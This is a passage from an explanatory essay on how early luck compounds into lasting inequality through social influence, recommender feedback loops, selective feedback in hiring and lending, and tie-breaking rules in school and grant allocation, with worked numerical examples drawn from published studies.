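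To observe the long-run outcome, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them seven questions with two answers each, such as which of two artworks they preferred. When participants saw no information about others' choices, 31% to 41% chose the less popular answer. In the main condition, participants saw running counts that began with about 93% of choices going to that answer. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less often. In all seven questions, the answer that was more popular without counts eventually took the majority.

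Van de Rijt also reanalyzed Music Lab, comparing the ranking of songs in each world with the ranking among visitors who saw no download counts. In the first experiment, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 for the first half of the downloads and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the second half, which is about as high as sampling noise allows. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from the first half to the second in seven of eight worlds but mostly stayed below that limit. In the eighth world it fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat the one that ranked first in every other world.

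This is good evidence that crowds can recover from a bad start, but it concerns the order of better and worse options. Crowds correct themselves by moving towards the option people prefer, so there is no correction to make when people like two options equally. Correction also doesn't undo the wider gaps between songs. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence exaggerated these differences in Music Lab, and U can stay high even when the ranks are correct because it compares shares.

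Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain when correction fails. Van de Rijt is one of the team. Their quantity M is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen as it goes from just behind to just ahead. The quantity d is the better option's advantage when the two are equally popular, so if 60% would choose it then, d = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. They proved that the worse option can keep a majority for good whenever M is larger than d, with a probability of at least

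2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

For M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this comes to 13%. They then reanalysed three experiments in which people answered questions one after another. The less appealing answer had a majority at the end of at least one run for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, and for 5 of the 26 where it did not.

For two equally appealing options, d is zero, so any jump is enough. If popularity affects choices only through which option is ahead, and M is 0.2, the leader has a 60% chance of being chosen next. The market then settles at 60–40, and luck decides which option leads. The jump was largest in an experiment that told participants which side was ahead but not by how much. In that experiment, the less likely side ended up ahead in at least one run for 19 of the 20 statements. A ranked list without counts gives people much the same information.

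### When people see only what is popular

In most of these experiments, people could still choose the unpopular option, but a recommender system often takes that choice away. Van de Rijt tested this in a further condition, where each participant could choose only between the answers given by two random earlier participants. If both had given the same answer, the computer recorded it again without asking. The popular answer was therefore shown more often, in exact proportion to its popularity.

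Let x be the share of earlier choices that went to the worse answer, and let p be the chance that someone who sees both answers picks it. Both earlier participants gave it with probability x², and they disagreed with probability 2x(1 − x). The worse answer's chance of the next choice is therefore

x² + 2x(1 − x)p,

which is larger than x whenever p is larger than 1/2. With free choice, an answer that starts with 93% of the counts needs 93% of the next choices to hold its position. With proportional exposure, it needs only just over half of the people who see both. In two of the seven questions, 54% and 55% of them chose it, and both questions locked in on the worse answer.

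If p is 1/2, the formula reduces to x. Two equally good options shown in this way therefore behave like a Pólya urn even if users don't care what is popular, because exposure alone provides the reinforcement. Any slight preference for the popular option makes the gap grow rather than just persist.

### How a small lead enters the training data

Most large platforms rank items by predicting what each user will do, not by raw popularity. The software first narrows millions of items to a few hundred candidates for each user, then a second model scores the candidates by how likely the user is to click, watch or buy. The highest-scoring items get the best positions on the screen. The system logs what the user saw and did, and engineers retrain the models on these logs, often daily or more frequently, which creates a feedback loop.

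Suppose two new videos, A and B, are equally good, and one in ten people who notice either video clicks on it. On the first day, the platform tests each video by showing it to 100 people in the top position. A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. Two equally good videos would differ by four or more clicks about 40% of the time by chance. But the model now predicts a click rate of 12% for A and 8% for B, so it puts A at the top and B further down, where only 40% of users notice it. The table shows average results for both videos over two more days with 1,000 viewers each.

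| Day | A's clicks | B's clicks | A's logged click rate so far | B's logged click rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 10.1% | 4.2% |

By the third day, A's logged rate is close to the true 10%, so its lucky start has almost no remaining effect on that rate. B's logged rate has moved away from its true rate. The log records 1,000 showings a day for B, although 600 of those users never noticed it, and the retrained model treats those 600 as people who saw the video and weren't interested. The ranking turned a small early difference into a much larger one in the training data, and more data will not correct it. If the candidate stage drops videos with a predicted rate below 5%, B is no longer shown after the second day and its record stops at 48 clicks.

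B could stay behind A even if it were the better video. In these positions, 60% of people don't notice B, so it overtakes A only if those who do are more than 2.5 times as likely to click as those who notice A.

A platform can correct much of the error in its estimates by counting only the showings that users probably noticed. By the end of the second day, B has 48 clicks from about 500 noticed showings, a rate of 9.6%. A's estimate is still higher, at 10.2%, so A keeps the top position and its 2.5-fold advantage in clicks. Ranking turns even a small difference in estimates into a large difference in exposure. With corrected estimates, the lead can change, but it does so less and less often as both records grow.

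Researchers first studied this loop mostly by simulation. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated recommenders that learned from users already following recommendations, and found that users' behaviour became more alike without users benefiting more. Mansoury and colleagues (2020) fed simulated responses back into several recommendation algorithms. The algorithms' bias towards popular items grew with each round, and generally affected minority users more.

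Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that simulations remain common because outsiders seldom get access to the experiments that platforms run on themselves. Even with access, researchers would have to deal with users influencing one another, so that what one group in a trial sees also affects the control group. Comparing the groups can also miss part of the feedback loop if both groups' clicks go into the same log.

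### A feed of equally good posts

In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network in which no post deserved more attention than any other. Their 1,000 software agents published posts, commented and reacted for 30 simulated days. When an agent opened its feed, it saw 12 posts from the previous 36 hours and picked one at random. Unequal exposure therefore came from the ranking rule, the network and chance, not from the quality of posts or the agents' tastes.

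When feeds showed the newest posts first, 38.5% of posts appeared in at least one feed, and the Gini coefficient for how often posts appeared was 0.68. When feeds showed the most popular posts first, only 1.8% of posts appeared in any feed, and the coefficient was 0.99. More than two thirds of the agents never had a post recommended to anyone. A post's popularity two hours after it went up had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure.

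Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked, gave the opposite result. Almost every post appeared somewhere, and the Gini coefficient was 0.20. This probably understates the inequality the method produces in practice, because the agents reacted at random and so had no shared tastes for it to pick up. Morini and colleagues note that collaborative filtering on real platforms is known to over-expose popular items.

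When up to 60% of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and posts were ranked by popularity, 74% of posts appeared in at least one feed, but exposure went disproportionately to agents with many connections. The best-connected group reached up to 40 percentage points more of the users than it did when the same kind of feed was ranked by recency. Ranking by popularity across the whole site did not favour well-connected agents in this way.

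When Morini and colleagues ran their simulation for up to 90 days instead of 30, fewer agents went without any exposure, especially when the ranking covered the whole site. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, site-wide popularity ranking came to spread exposure more equally among agents than popularity ranking that favoured followed accounts. This is probably because posts expire after 36 hours, so an author with one lucky post starts again from nothing, whereas a well-connected author brings the same audience to every new post. The network's moderating effect on popularity disappeared when the simulated population was larger, so the exact figures should not be carried over to a real platform.

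### The follower model

Followers do not expire after 36 hours, and a model by Pagan and colleagues, which they checked against data from Twitter and the streaming site Twitch, concentrates on them. There are n creators, whose quality everybody ranks in the same order. At each step, every user gets a recommendation for one creator, and follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the user already follows. Nobody unfollows anyone. Under popularity-based recommendation, creator i's chance of being recommended is

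(1 + followers of i) / (n + total followers of all creators).

This is close to a Pólya urn in which every creator starts with one ball, except that a recommendation adds a ball only when the user doesn't already follow someone at least as good as the recommended creator.

Every user eventually follows the best creator, because following others first doesn't prevent it. The second-best creator gets only the users who meet them before meeting the best. If users meet creators in random order, that is half of the users on average, and the creator ranked i gets 1/i of them. Average follower counts therefore match the quality ranking, but creators next to each other in the middle of the ranking have similar averages. With 49,500 users, the 50th-best creator averages 990 followers and the 51st 971, and the 51st ends up ahead by chance about one time in three. Popularity-based recommendation adds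 another source of luck, since a creator who gains a few followers in the first steps will meet more users before the better creators do.

Ionescu and colleagues used the model to study luck among influencers. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*: recommending by popularity may be fair in expectation, but any given creator has a rather low chance of a fair outcome. An outcome is fair for the creator ranked i in quality if that creator finishes among the i most followed. By this definition, the creator ranked 50th in quality is treated unfairly whether they finish 51st or 90th, while a creator who finishes far higher than their quality warrants still counts as fairly treated.

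### Showing creators in both orders

Jaoua and colleagues looked for a recommendation rule that would remove luck from this model. In theory, a platform can do this perfectly by showing every possible order of the creators to equal numbers of users. Each creator then ends up with exactly the 1/i share above, and everyone finishes in the right place. But ten creators would require 3.6 million users, and users would spend a long time looking at creators they don't like.

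Their practical version uses pairs. The platform lists every ordered pair of creators, so that X before Y and Y before X both appear, and assigns k users to each pair. These users see the two creators in that order in their first two recommendations. Everybody follows the first creator they see, which gives each creator k(n − 1) followers. At the second step, users follow the new creator only if they are better than the first. The creator ranked i is better than n − i others, so they gain k(n − i) more followers, for a total of

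k(2n − i − 1).

The total falls as i rises, so after two steps the follower counts are in the right order. With 100 creators and 49,500 users, there are 9,900 ordered pairs and k = 5, so the best creator has 990 followers, the second-best 985, and the worst 495. Showing both orders is essential because if X always came first, every user shown the pair would follow X, whether or not X was better.

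After these two steps, the platform can go back to its usual rule. Jaoua and colleagues simulated this setting in 20,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. Each creator's long-run outcome was fair in at least 80% of runs. Without the paired start, that minimum was 57% when the platform recommended by popularity and 58% when it recommended at random. Creators in the middle of the ranking gained most, with fair outcomes about 30% more often. Some luck remains even with the paired start, probably because neighbouring creators begin only five followers apart and later recommendations can reverse their order. Users found good creators about as quickly as they did without the paired start.

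Random recommendation did hardly better than recommendation by popularity, even though giving everybody the same chance of being shown is often the first remedy people suggest. It equalises how often creators appear, but users still see some creators before someone better and others after, and in this model that order determines who gets followed.

Real users are less consistent than the simulated ones. Jaoua and colleagues let each user follow a better creator with probability p and a worse one with probability 1 − p, and proved that the better creator of a pair comes out ahead at least 95% of the time if

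k ≥ 20(1 − p)(3 + 4p²) / [p(2p − 1)²].

At p = 0.9, the method needs 22 users for each ordered pair, or about 218,000 users for 100 creators. At p = 0.7, it needs 266 users per pair, or about 2.6 million in all. The number of users needed rises quickly as tastes get noisier, at least if the platform wants to compare every pair reliably.

Fairness is harder to improve on platforms that already have a rating history. To imitate such a platform, Jaoua and colleagues took 100 film-noir titles from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and measured their quality by IMDb rankings. They started the simulation from progressively larger portions of the real rating history. With less than 5% of the history loaded, more than 70% of outcomes were fair after a paired start, which was better than either rule alone. At 5.3%, all three approaches performed about equally. With more history, the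 paired start fell to about 40% and did worse than recommending by popularity. When the simulation started from 8.9% of the history, the loss was greatest for the weakest films, which had up to 20% fewer fair outcomes than under popularity ranking.

The simulation had to assume how people would respond to films they were never shown, and IMDb's rankings may themselves reflect which films got attention. But one obstacle follows from the model alone. Suppose every user follows the best and third-best creators, and nobody follows the second-best. This injustice is permanent, because users who already follow someone better won't follow the second-best creator even if the platform recommends that creator to everybody. The result depends on users looking only for someone better than their current favourites. Jaoua and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people behave like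 that from one visit to the next, and they are still developing versions of the model for users with different tastes.

They suggest that an established platform could run the paired comparison on its newcomers, who follow nobody, so it works as it does on a new platform. If newcomers rank a sample of creators differently from existing followers, the difference would point to creators whose position is probably due more to history than to quality. The platform could then use the newcomers' ranking to adjust what it recommends to everyone else.

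## Learning only about people who were already chosen

Selective feedback means learning only about the claimants who were chosen. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A gig platform sees the quality of work only from the workers it sent out, and police patrols discover crime only where they go. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, since nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have come back for trial. By contrast, a video near the bottom of a feed still gets a few clicks, so the platform keeps learning something about it.

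### Why only one kind of mistake lasts

Suppose a platform sends workers to jobs, and every worker succeeds 70% of the time. The platform does not know this. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n jobs, its estimate of a worker's success rate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

A new worker therefore starts at 1/2. The platform keeps offering work while the estimate is above 0.45, and updates it after each job.

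| Worker's record | Estimate | Share of all workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the first job | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.3 = 30% | no more work |
| Succeeds, then fails | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | a third job |
| Succeeds, fails, fails | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.3% | no more work |

Although all the workers are equally good, 30% stop getting work after one job, and the total rises to 36.3% by the third. Another 2.6% drop out after the fifth job, with two successes and three failures, and the total eventually reaches about 41%. The other 59% keep working, and the estimates of their success rates approach the true rate of 70%.

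Suppose some workers succeed only 30% of the time. A few of them start with a run of successes, but the platform keeps giving them jobs, and its estimate falls towards 30% as their record grows. The platform eventually drops every worker with this success rate, after two or three jobs on average. It therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because the estimate of 1/3 can change only if the worker gets another job. Another platform may offer one, unless it screens with the same software.

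The size of the effect depends on how much a single job changes the platform's estimate of a worker. If the platform credited each new worker with seven successes in ten jobs, one failure would lower the estimate only to 7/11, or 0.64, and the platform would drop fewer than one worker in 200. Extra starting balls in a Pólya urn limit the influence of early draws in the same way. But the platform would need to know in advance that newcomers are usually good.

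Psychologists and economists call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias arises even if the underrated option is still tried, as long as it is tried less often than the others. Suppose every worker on a platform has a 70% chance of succeeding at each job. The platform gives nine more jobs to workers who succeed at their first and one more to workers who fail, then rates each worker by the plain average of their record. On average, the first group is rated (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10 = 73% and the second (0 + 0.7)/2 = 35%. Since 70% of workers are in the first group, the mean rating is 61.6%, below the true rate of 70%.

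### Rational learners also stop too early

The platform in the example ignores what it could learn by giving a failed worker another try. A learner that counted that benefit might still stop experimenting too early. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who can charge one of a few prices and does not know how well each would sell. Even a seller who follows the most profitable long-run strategy may settle permanently on a worse price. Trying another price costs money now, and any gain from what the seller learns is worth less the later it comes.

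A labour-market model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, shows how often this happens. An employer earns v per unit of time from a capable worker, nothing from an incapable one, and s from a safe alternative. Capable workers produce visible successes at random moments, at an average rate of λ, and incapable workers never do. If r is the rate at which the employer discounts the future, it should give up on a worker once the probability that the worker is capable falls to

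rs / (rv + λ(v − s)).

With v = 1, s = 0.1, r = 1 and λ = 2, that threshold is 0.1/2.8, or 3.6%. An employer who cares only about the present gives up at 10%. Suppose a worker starts with a one-in-three chance of being capable, or odds of 1 to 2. As time passes without a success, the odds fall in proportion to the chance that a capable worker would have had none by then. The employer who looks ahead stops at odds of 1 to 27, so a capable worker loses the job for good with probability 2/27, or 7.4%. The short-sighted employer stops at 1 to 9, which raises that probability to 22%. Looking ahead removes about two thirds of the mistakes in this case, and an employer has no financial reason to remove the rest.

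### When a small difference spirals

Bardhi and colleagues found that when two workers compete for one job and the employer rates one very slightly higher, the outcome depends on what the job reveals about the worker who gets it.

In some jobs, mostly failures get noticed. Airline pilots and routine surgeons are examples. The employer starts with the higher-rated worker, A, and each day without a failure raises A's rating further. Worker B gets a chance only if A is incapable and has been caught. Let p be the probability that A is capable, and let λ now be the rate at which an incapable worker's failures occur. As B's rating approaches A's, the ratio of B's expected lifetime earnings to A's approaches

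(1 − p) × λ/(λ + r).

With p = 1/3, λ = 2 and r = 1, B can expect 44% of A's earnings, however small the initial difference was. Faster detection would help B, but even if employers caught incapable workers instantly, B could expect only 67%. B's share falls as the proportion of capable workers rises, because A is less likely to fail. If nine workers in ten were capable, B could expect only 10%, even with instant detection.

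In other jobs, such as high-stakes sales or academic research, employers mostly notice successes. The employer again starts with A, but A's rating falls as long as A has no success, and soon equals B's. From then on the employer divides the work equally until one of them succeeds. If A starts at 35% and B at 33.3%, A has a 2.5% chance of a success before the ratings meet. Bardhi and colleagues call such jobs self-correcting because the gap between the two workers' expected earnings shrinks to zero as the gap between their initial ratings does.

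That result concerns the workers' chances, however, and their outcomes can still be very unequal. In the model, the first worker to succeed gets all the work from then on. If both are capable, the other may never work again, only because they did not succeed first. Jobs that track successes remove the advantage of a higher initial rating, but chance still decides which of two equally capable workers gets the work.

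Bardhi and colleagues present A and B as members of two social groups, one of which employers rate slightly higher. But the calculation does not require two groups, and the same ratio applies to two people from one group whose test scores differ by a point. Hiding group membership, which Bardhi and colleagues suggest as an easy remedy, would not help B if the difference were in test scores.

A pass-or-fail interview gives B only a limited chance of going first, because B must pass while A fails. Even when the interview is almost perfectly accurate, the probability of this is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds one in four. A finely graded score can bring B's chance close to one half. Flexible wages do not close the gap, because employers with few jobs to fill still hire the higher-rated workers first. The model fits jobs with occasional, dramatic evidence. Bardhi and colleagues say it fits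 work with continuous tracking, such as driving for Uber, less well.

### People a model never observes again

Each worker discussed so far had an individual record. A lender's model judges an applicant by the records of similar people, so it can shut out someone who has never failed to repay a loan. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses the term censoring for cases where a system refuses everyone with certain features in every period, and so never gets data on how any of them would have done. The features need not be protected attributes, and one example in the paper is people under 35 without a credit card. About 26 million people in the United States have no credit history. They need one to get credit, and can hardly build one without credit.

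Chien and colleagues simulated a lender for 12 periods, with 100 new applicants in each. The lender retrained its model every period and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 50%. About 15% of applicants had a particular trait, and the initial data happened to contain nobody with that trait who had repaid. The lender approved 0% of these applicants, compared with 58.6% when it started from representative data. In six variations of the simulation, it approved between 0% and 2.7% of them, compared with 34% to 66% with representative data. Retraining didn't help because the lender added only people the previous model had approved to its training data.

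The problem didn't show in the lender's own figures. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random person who repays above a random person who doesn't. Among approved applicants, the lender's model scored 0.795, slightly better than the 0.779 scored by the model of a lender with representative data. Among all applicants, it scored 0.671, against 0.777. A lender comparing the two models only on its approved applicants would have preferred the worse one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that researchers found the same difficulty with credit algorithms, whose results on approved applicants were misleading about both their accuracy and their fairness among everyone who applied.

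Faulty records can have the same effect as missing ones. In another example by Chien and colleagues, 70 of 100 applicants with the same features would repay, but the records wrongly list 40% of those repayments as defaults. The records therefore show only 42 repayments per 100 applicants (70 × 0.6), which is below the 50% threshold, so the model rejects all of them. Tightening the approval rule once, for instance during a recession, can also exclude a group permanently, because no new data on its members arrive afterwards.

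Many systems also count a missing outcome as a bad one. Suppose recruiting software shows a candidate in 20 of 100 relevant searches, recruiters invite the candidate in ten of those, and three invitations lead to a job. If the training data list the other 97 searches as failures, 80 of those failures come from searches in which no recruiter saw the candidate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends marking such cases as missing. This avoids false evidence against the candidate, just as counting only noticed showings did for the lower-ranked video, but the outcomes are still unknown. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes filling them in with predictions, so the result depends on how accurately the model predicts outcomes for people it has never observed.

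### What a first job is worth

If selective feedback keeps good workers out, randomly giving some of them a first job should help them even after the job ends. *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais 2013, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) tested this on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace that is now part of Upwork. Employers there had to rate each worker publicly from one to five at the end of a job.

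Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of up to ten hours, and 3,767 people applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Pallais offered jobs to 952 of them, chosen at random, and used the other 2,815 as a control group. About three quarters of the hired workers had never had an oDesk job. They copied census records into a spreadsheet, and Pallais rated them on speed, accuracy and punctuality, matching the usual spread of ratings on the site. Half of the hired workers could receive only a short, uninformative comment. The other half could receive a detailed one giving their speed, accuracy and whether they had met the deadline, but only if they had earned at least four points.

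Among these newcomers, the job and a short comment raised the share who found other work in the next two months from 12% to 30%. Average earnings rose from about $10 to $27. These averages include people who earned nothing and exclude pay from the experimental job. Newcomers also raised the hourly wage on their profiles by about 10%. The short comment made no significant difference to workers who already had a record, as one would expect if the benefit came from information. Pallais spent $16.64 per hire, and the average gain in earnings across all hired workers was about $20 after two months and $66 after six.

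The timing supports this explanation. During the job, other employers could see that somebody had hired the workers but not how they had done, and the workers were no more likely than the control group to get other work. They began to get more work than the control group in the week after the ratings appeared. Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, since they worked for 7.6 hours on average and received no training.

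More information didn't help everyone. Experienced workers eligible for detailed comments earned $187 on average over the two months, compared with $101 for those with short comments, but newcomers gained little from the extra detail. Among workers rated four or five, publishing that they had met the deadline raised their earnings by $24, and publishing that they had missed it lowered them by $35. Even with a job and a rating, 70% of the newcomers given short comments found no other work within two months.

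The hired workers may have taken jobs from others. Pallais compared the site's 74 job categories and found that employment rose and wages fell in those where the experiment had hired more people. Under plausible assumptions, the gains exceeded the cost of the experiment. But this comparison was not randomised, so the evidence from it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on the workers themselves.

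Ordinary employers had little incentive to hire these people, because an employer who tries a newcomer pays for supervision and risks bad work, while the public rating mostly benefits the worker and later employers. Newcomers could compensate the employer by asking for less, but in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) found that only 17% of inexperienced applicants on a large freelancing platform bid below the posted budget. They then sent 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs, half from profiles with no history, and randomly set each bid at 80% or 100% of the budget. The lower bids got more replies, and the gain was larger for newcomers than for experienced workers.

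In a second experiment with 481 novices from 37 low- and middle-income countries, 5.5% bid below a job's budget. When the advertisement added that the employer would not judge quality by price, 20.5% did. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical novice would need about 200 applications, and $290 in fees, to learn by trial and error that low bids work. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, found that new workers on a large online platform bid low and raised their bids after their first reviews. The two findings are compatible because Cui compared newcomers' bids with their own later bids, while Ahmed and colleagues compared novices' bids with the job's budget. A newcomer who can't afford to work cheaply has a harder time getting noticed than an equally good one who can.

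Training seems to be a poor substitute for a first job. The World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a government programme in El Salvador that taught people to create profiles, write proposals and deal with clients. The programme got them onto freelancing platforms, but the effects didn't last.

### When later arrivals gain

The first claimant to get a trial has an advantage when the trial builds a record for that person. When the system is testing something else, such as a road or a restaurant, the first person takes the risk and later people benefit. A navigation app that sends an early driver down an untested road can send later drivers the same way if the road turns out to be fast.

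Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, measured this advantage. In their simplest case, two users come to a system once a day, one after the other, and the system picks one of two options for each. Every day, each option's value is a new random number between 0 and 1, which stays the same all day. The first user always gets option 1, worth 1/2 on average. If it turns out to be worth at least 1/2, the second user gets it too, and otherwise the second user gets option 2. The second user's average is therefore

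1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8,

which is 1/8 more than the first user's. The algorithm ignores who the users are, so the order of arrival explains the whole difference.

If the same person always comes second, the gap grows by 1/8 a day, to 12.5 after 100 days and 1,250 after 10,000. If the order is random each day, the gap averages zero, and its typical size is √(T/12) after T days, or about 2.9 after 100 days and 29 after 10,000. This typical gap still grows, but it shrinks as a share of what each person has received.

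Ben-Porat and colleagues also considered a system that nudges the user who is ahead to come earlier, for instance with a notification. They proved that if later arrivals do at least as well on average, the expected gap stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the system runs. The limit is loose. With two users and a nudge that puts them in the intended order 75% of the time, it allows a gap of about 70, which is more than random order would typically produce in 50,000 days.

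Another option is to limit the advantage. For two users who arrive in random order, Ben-Porat and colleagues designed a rule that gives the second user the untested option only when doing so cannot push the gap between them above 1. Without any shared information, the two users together receive 1 a day on average. The unrestricted system raises that to 1.125, and the rule guarantees at least 1.0625, which keeps about half of the benefit of learning.

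## Tie-breaking rules and matching markets

In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the gap between two users grew every day if they always arrived in the same order, and stayed small if the order was random. Any system with more equally rated claimants than places needs a tie-breaking rule, and a rule that produces the same order each time can create lasting inequality without a feedback loop.

### Where ties come from

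Many ties come from criteria that sort people into a few large groups. High schools in Chile, for example, give priority to applicants with a sibling at the school, to disadvantaged students up to a quota, to children of staff and to former students (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026, *Rules, Choice, and Chance*). Applicants in the same group are tied. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, call such priorities coarse.

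Rounding also creates ties, which matter most at a cut-off. If 1,000 applicants take an exam and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 10, about 89 of them score 84 or more and about 17 score exactly 83. At a college with 100 places, those 17 compete for the last 11.

Reporting the scores to two decimal places would separate these 17 people, but mostly by measurement error, since anyone would score slightly differently on another day. If that error has a standard deviation of 3 points, an applicant with 81 points has only a 59% chance of being better than one with 80. *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard for such near-ties. An applicant with a 59% chance of deserving priority over another should have at least a 59% chance of getting a place they prefer to the other's.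 The college could meet this standard by drawing a ranking at random with those odds and letting applicants choose places in that order. Ranking strictly by score would give the applicant with 81 points priority every time.

### What each rule carries into the next round

The rules in common use differ in how much of one round's order they repeat in the next.

| Rule | What carries over |
|---|---|
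| Fresh lottery | Nothing |
| One fixed random number per person | The whole order |
| Account number | The whole order, usually with the oldest accounts first |
| Alphabetical order | The whole order, which is also the same in every other system that sorts by name |
| Timestamp | Whatever makes someone fast, such as alerts, free time or, among AI agents, response speed |
| Distance | Location, such as a family's home or the place where a driver's last ride ended |
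| Rotation | A record of who has had a turn, which puts past winners last |

Often nobody chooses the tie-breaking rule. Python's standard sorting function, for example, leaves tied items in the order it received them. If the list comes from a database that returns the oldest accounts first, ties go to the oldest accounts, although the program contains no rule about account age.

Under a 2026 reform, Chile computes lottery numbers for school applicants by hashing instead of drawing them. Hashing turns the identifiers of the student and the programme into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A student who applies to the same programme again would therefore get the same number, unless the calculation also includes something that changes from year to year.

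### A hundred applicants and ten places

Suppose the same 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 places in each of ten rounds. If a new lottery breaks the tie each round, an applicant misses out in any one round with probability 0.9, and in all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About 35 people never win, 39 win once and 26 win more than once. If ties are always broken in the same fixed order, the same ten people win every round and the other 90 never win. If the places rotate, everyone wins exactly once.

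| Rule | Selection rate in each round | Never win in ten rounds | Gini coefficient after 10 rounds | Gini coefficient after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh lottery | 10% | about 35 | about 0.50 | about 0.17 |
| Fixed order | 10% | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the five sellers' monthly orders, nobody could tell the three rules apart from the results of a single round. The fresh lottery leaves many people with nothing at first, but its inequality shrinks over repeated rounds, while the fixed order's stays the same.

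Timestamps usually come somewhere in between. If 20 of the applicants have set up alerts and always apply within a minute, and chance decides who is fastest among them, each of the 20 wins about half the time. The other 80 never win, although the rule is open to everyone and the applicants are equally good.

A fixed order does much less harm if winners leave the pool, because it then works as a queue, and all 100 applicants have a place after ten rounds. Subsidised housing works this way, because a family that gets a flat stops applying. Arnosti and Shi (2017), in *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, found that a common lottery, in which one draw counts for every flat, comes close to the best possible match between families and flats. A family with a good number can turn down an unsuitable flat and wait for a better one, whereas a family that faces a new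 lottery each time has reason to take whatever it wins. But families with poor numbers can wait a very long time if new families with better numbers keep joining, and the common lottery does little to direct flats to the families that need them most.

### From a near-tie to a career gap

The fresh lottery in the example averages out because winning one round has no effect on the next. If past winners had priority in later ties, perhaps because they had a track record, the ten winners of the first draw would win all ten rounds, as they would under a fixed order.

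In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch research grant programme that has given out about €2 billion. They used the review scores and funding decisions for all proposals by recent PhDs to compare applicants who scored just above the funding line with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost the same, but over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much research funding.

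Regression discontinuity treats a cut-off as something close to a lottery. Applicants a fraction of a point apart on either side should be alike on average, so a later gap between them probably comes from the decision. The comparison applies only to people near the cut-off. *Breaking Ties* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to New York's high schools, some of which break ties by test scores and others by lottery.

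Bol and colleagues concluded that having won a grant was itself an advantage in later competitions. They found no evidence that the first grant had paid for research that made the winners better candidates. If it had, the later funding gap would partly reflect real differences, as with the translator whose first jobs gave her practice. Part of the gap also arose because applicants who had missed out applied for further grants less often.

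When some applicants give up, a large gap can develop even if reviewers ignore past awards. If every application has a 15% chance, someone who applies four more times has a 48% chance of winning at least once, compared with 28% for someone who applies twice. Breaking near-ties by lottery would not prevent this unless the losers knew they had lost by chance and kept applying.

### How deferred acceptance assigns school places

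In a grant competition, one decision affects later ones over several years. A school lottery can have a similar effect in a single round of assignments, because the same lottery number may be used at every school on a student's list.

New York, Chile and many other places assign students to schools by deferred acceptance. Every student submits a ranked list of schools and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and each school again keeps the highest-priority students from among its new applicants and those it was already holding. The places become final when no school rejects anyone.

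Because acceptance is provisional, students lose nothing by trying for their favourite school first. If that school rejects them, they can still displace someone at their second choice. Their best strategy is therefore always to list schools in their true order, a property that economists call strategy-proofness.

In a simple example, three students apply to three schools with one place each. Ana prefers South, then North, then East. Ben and Cara both prefer North, then South, then East. The schools give all three students equal priority, so lottery numbers break the ties, and a lower number is better.

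With one number for all schools, let Ana draw 1, Cara 2 and Ben 3.

1. Ana applies to South, which keeps her. Ben and Cara apply to North, which keeps Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to South, but Ana has the better number there too, so South rejects him.
3. Ben applies to East and gets the place.

Ana and Cara have their first choices, and Ben has his last. His number counted against him at both North and South.

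Now each school draws its own numbers. North's are the same as before, but at South, Ben has 1, Ana has 2 and Cara has 3.

1. Ana applies to South, which keeps her. North again keeps Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to South, where he now has the best number, so South keeps him and rejects Ana.
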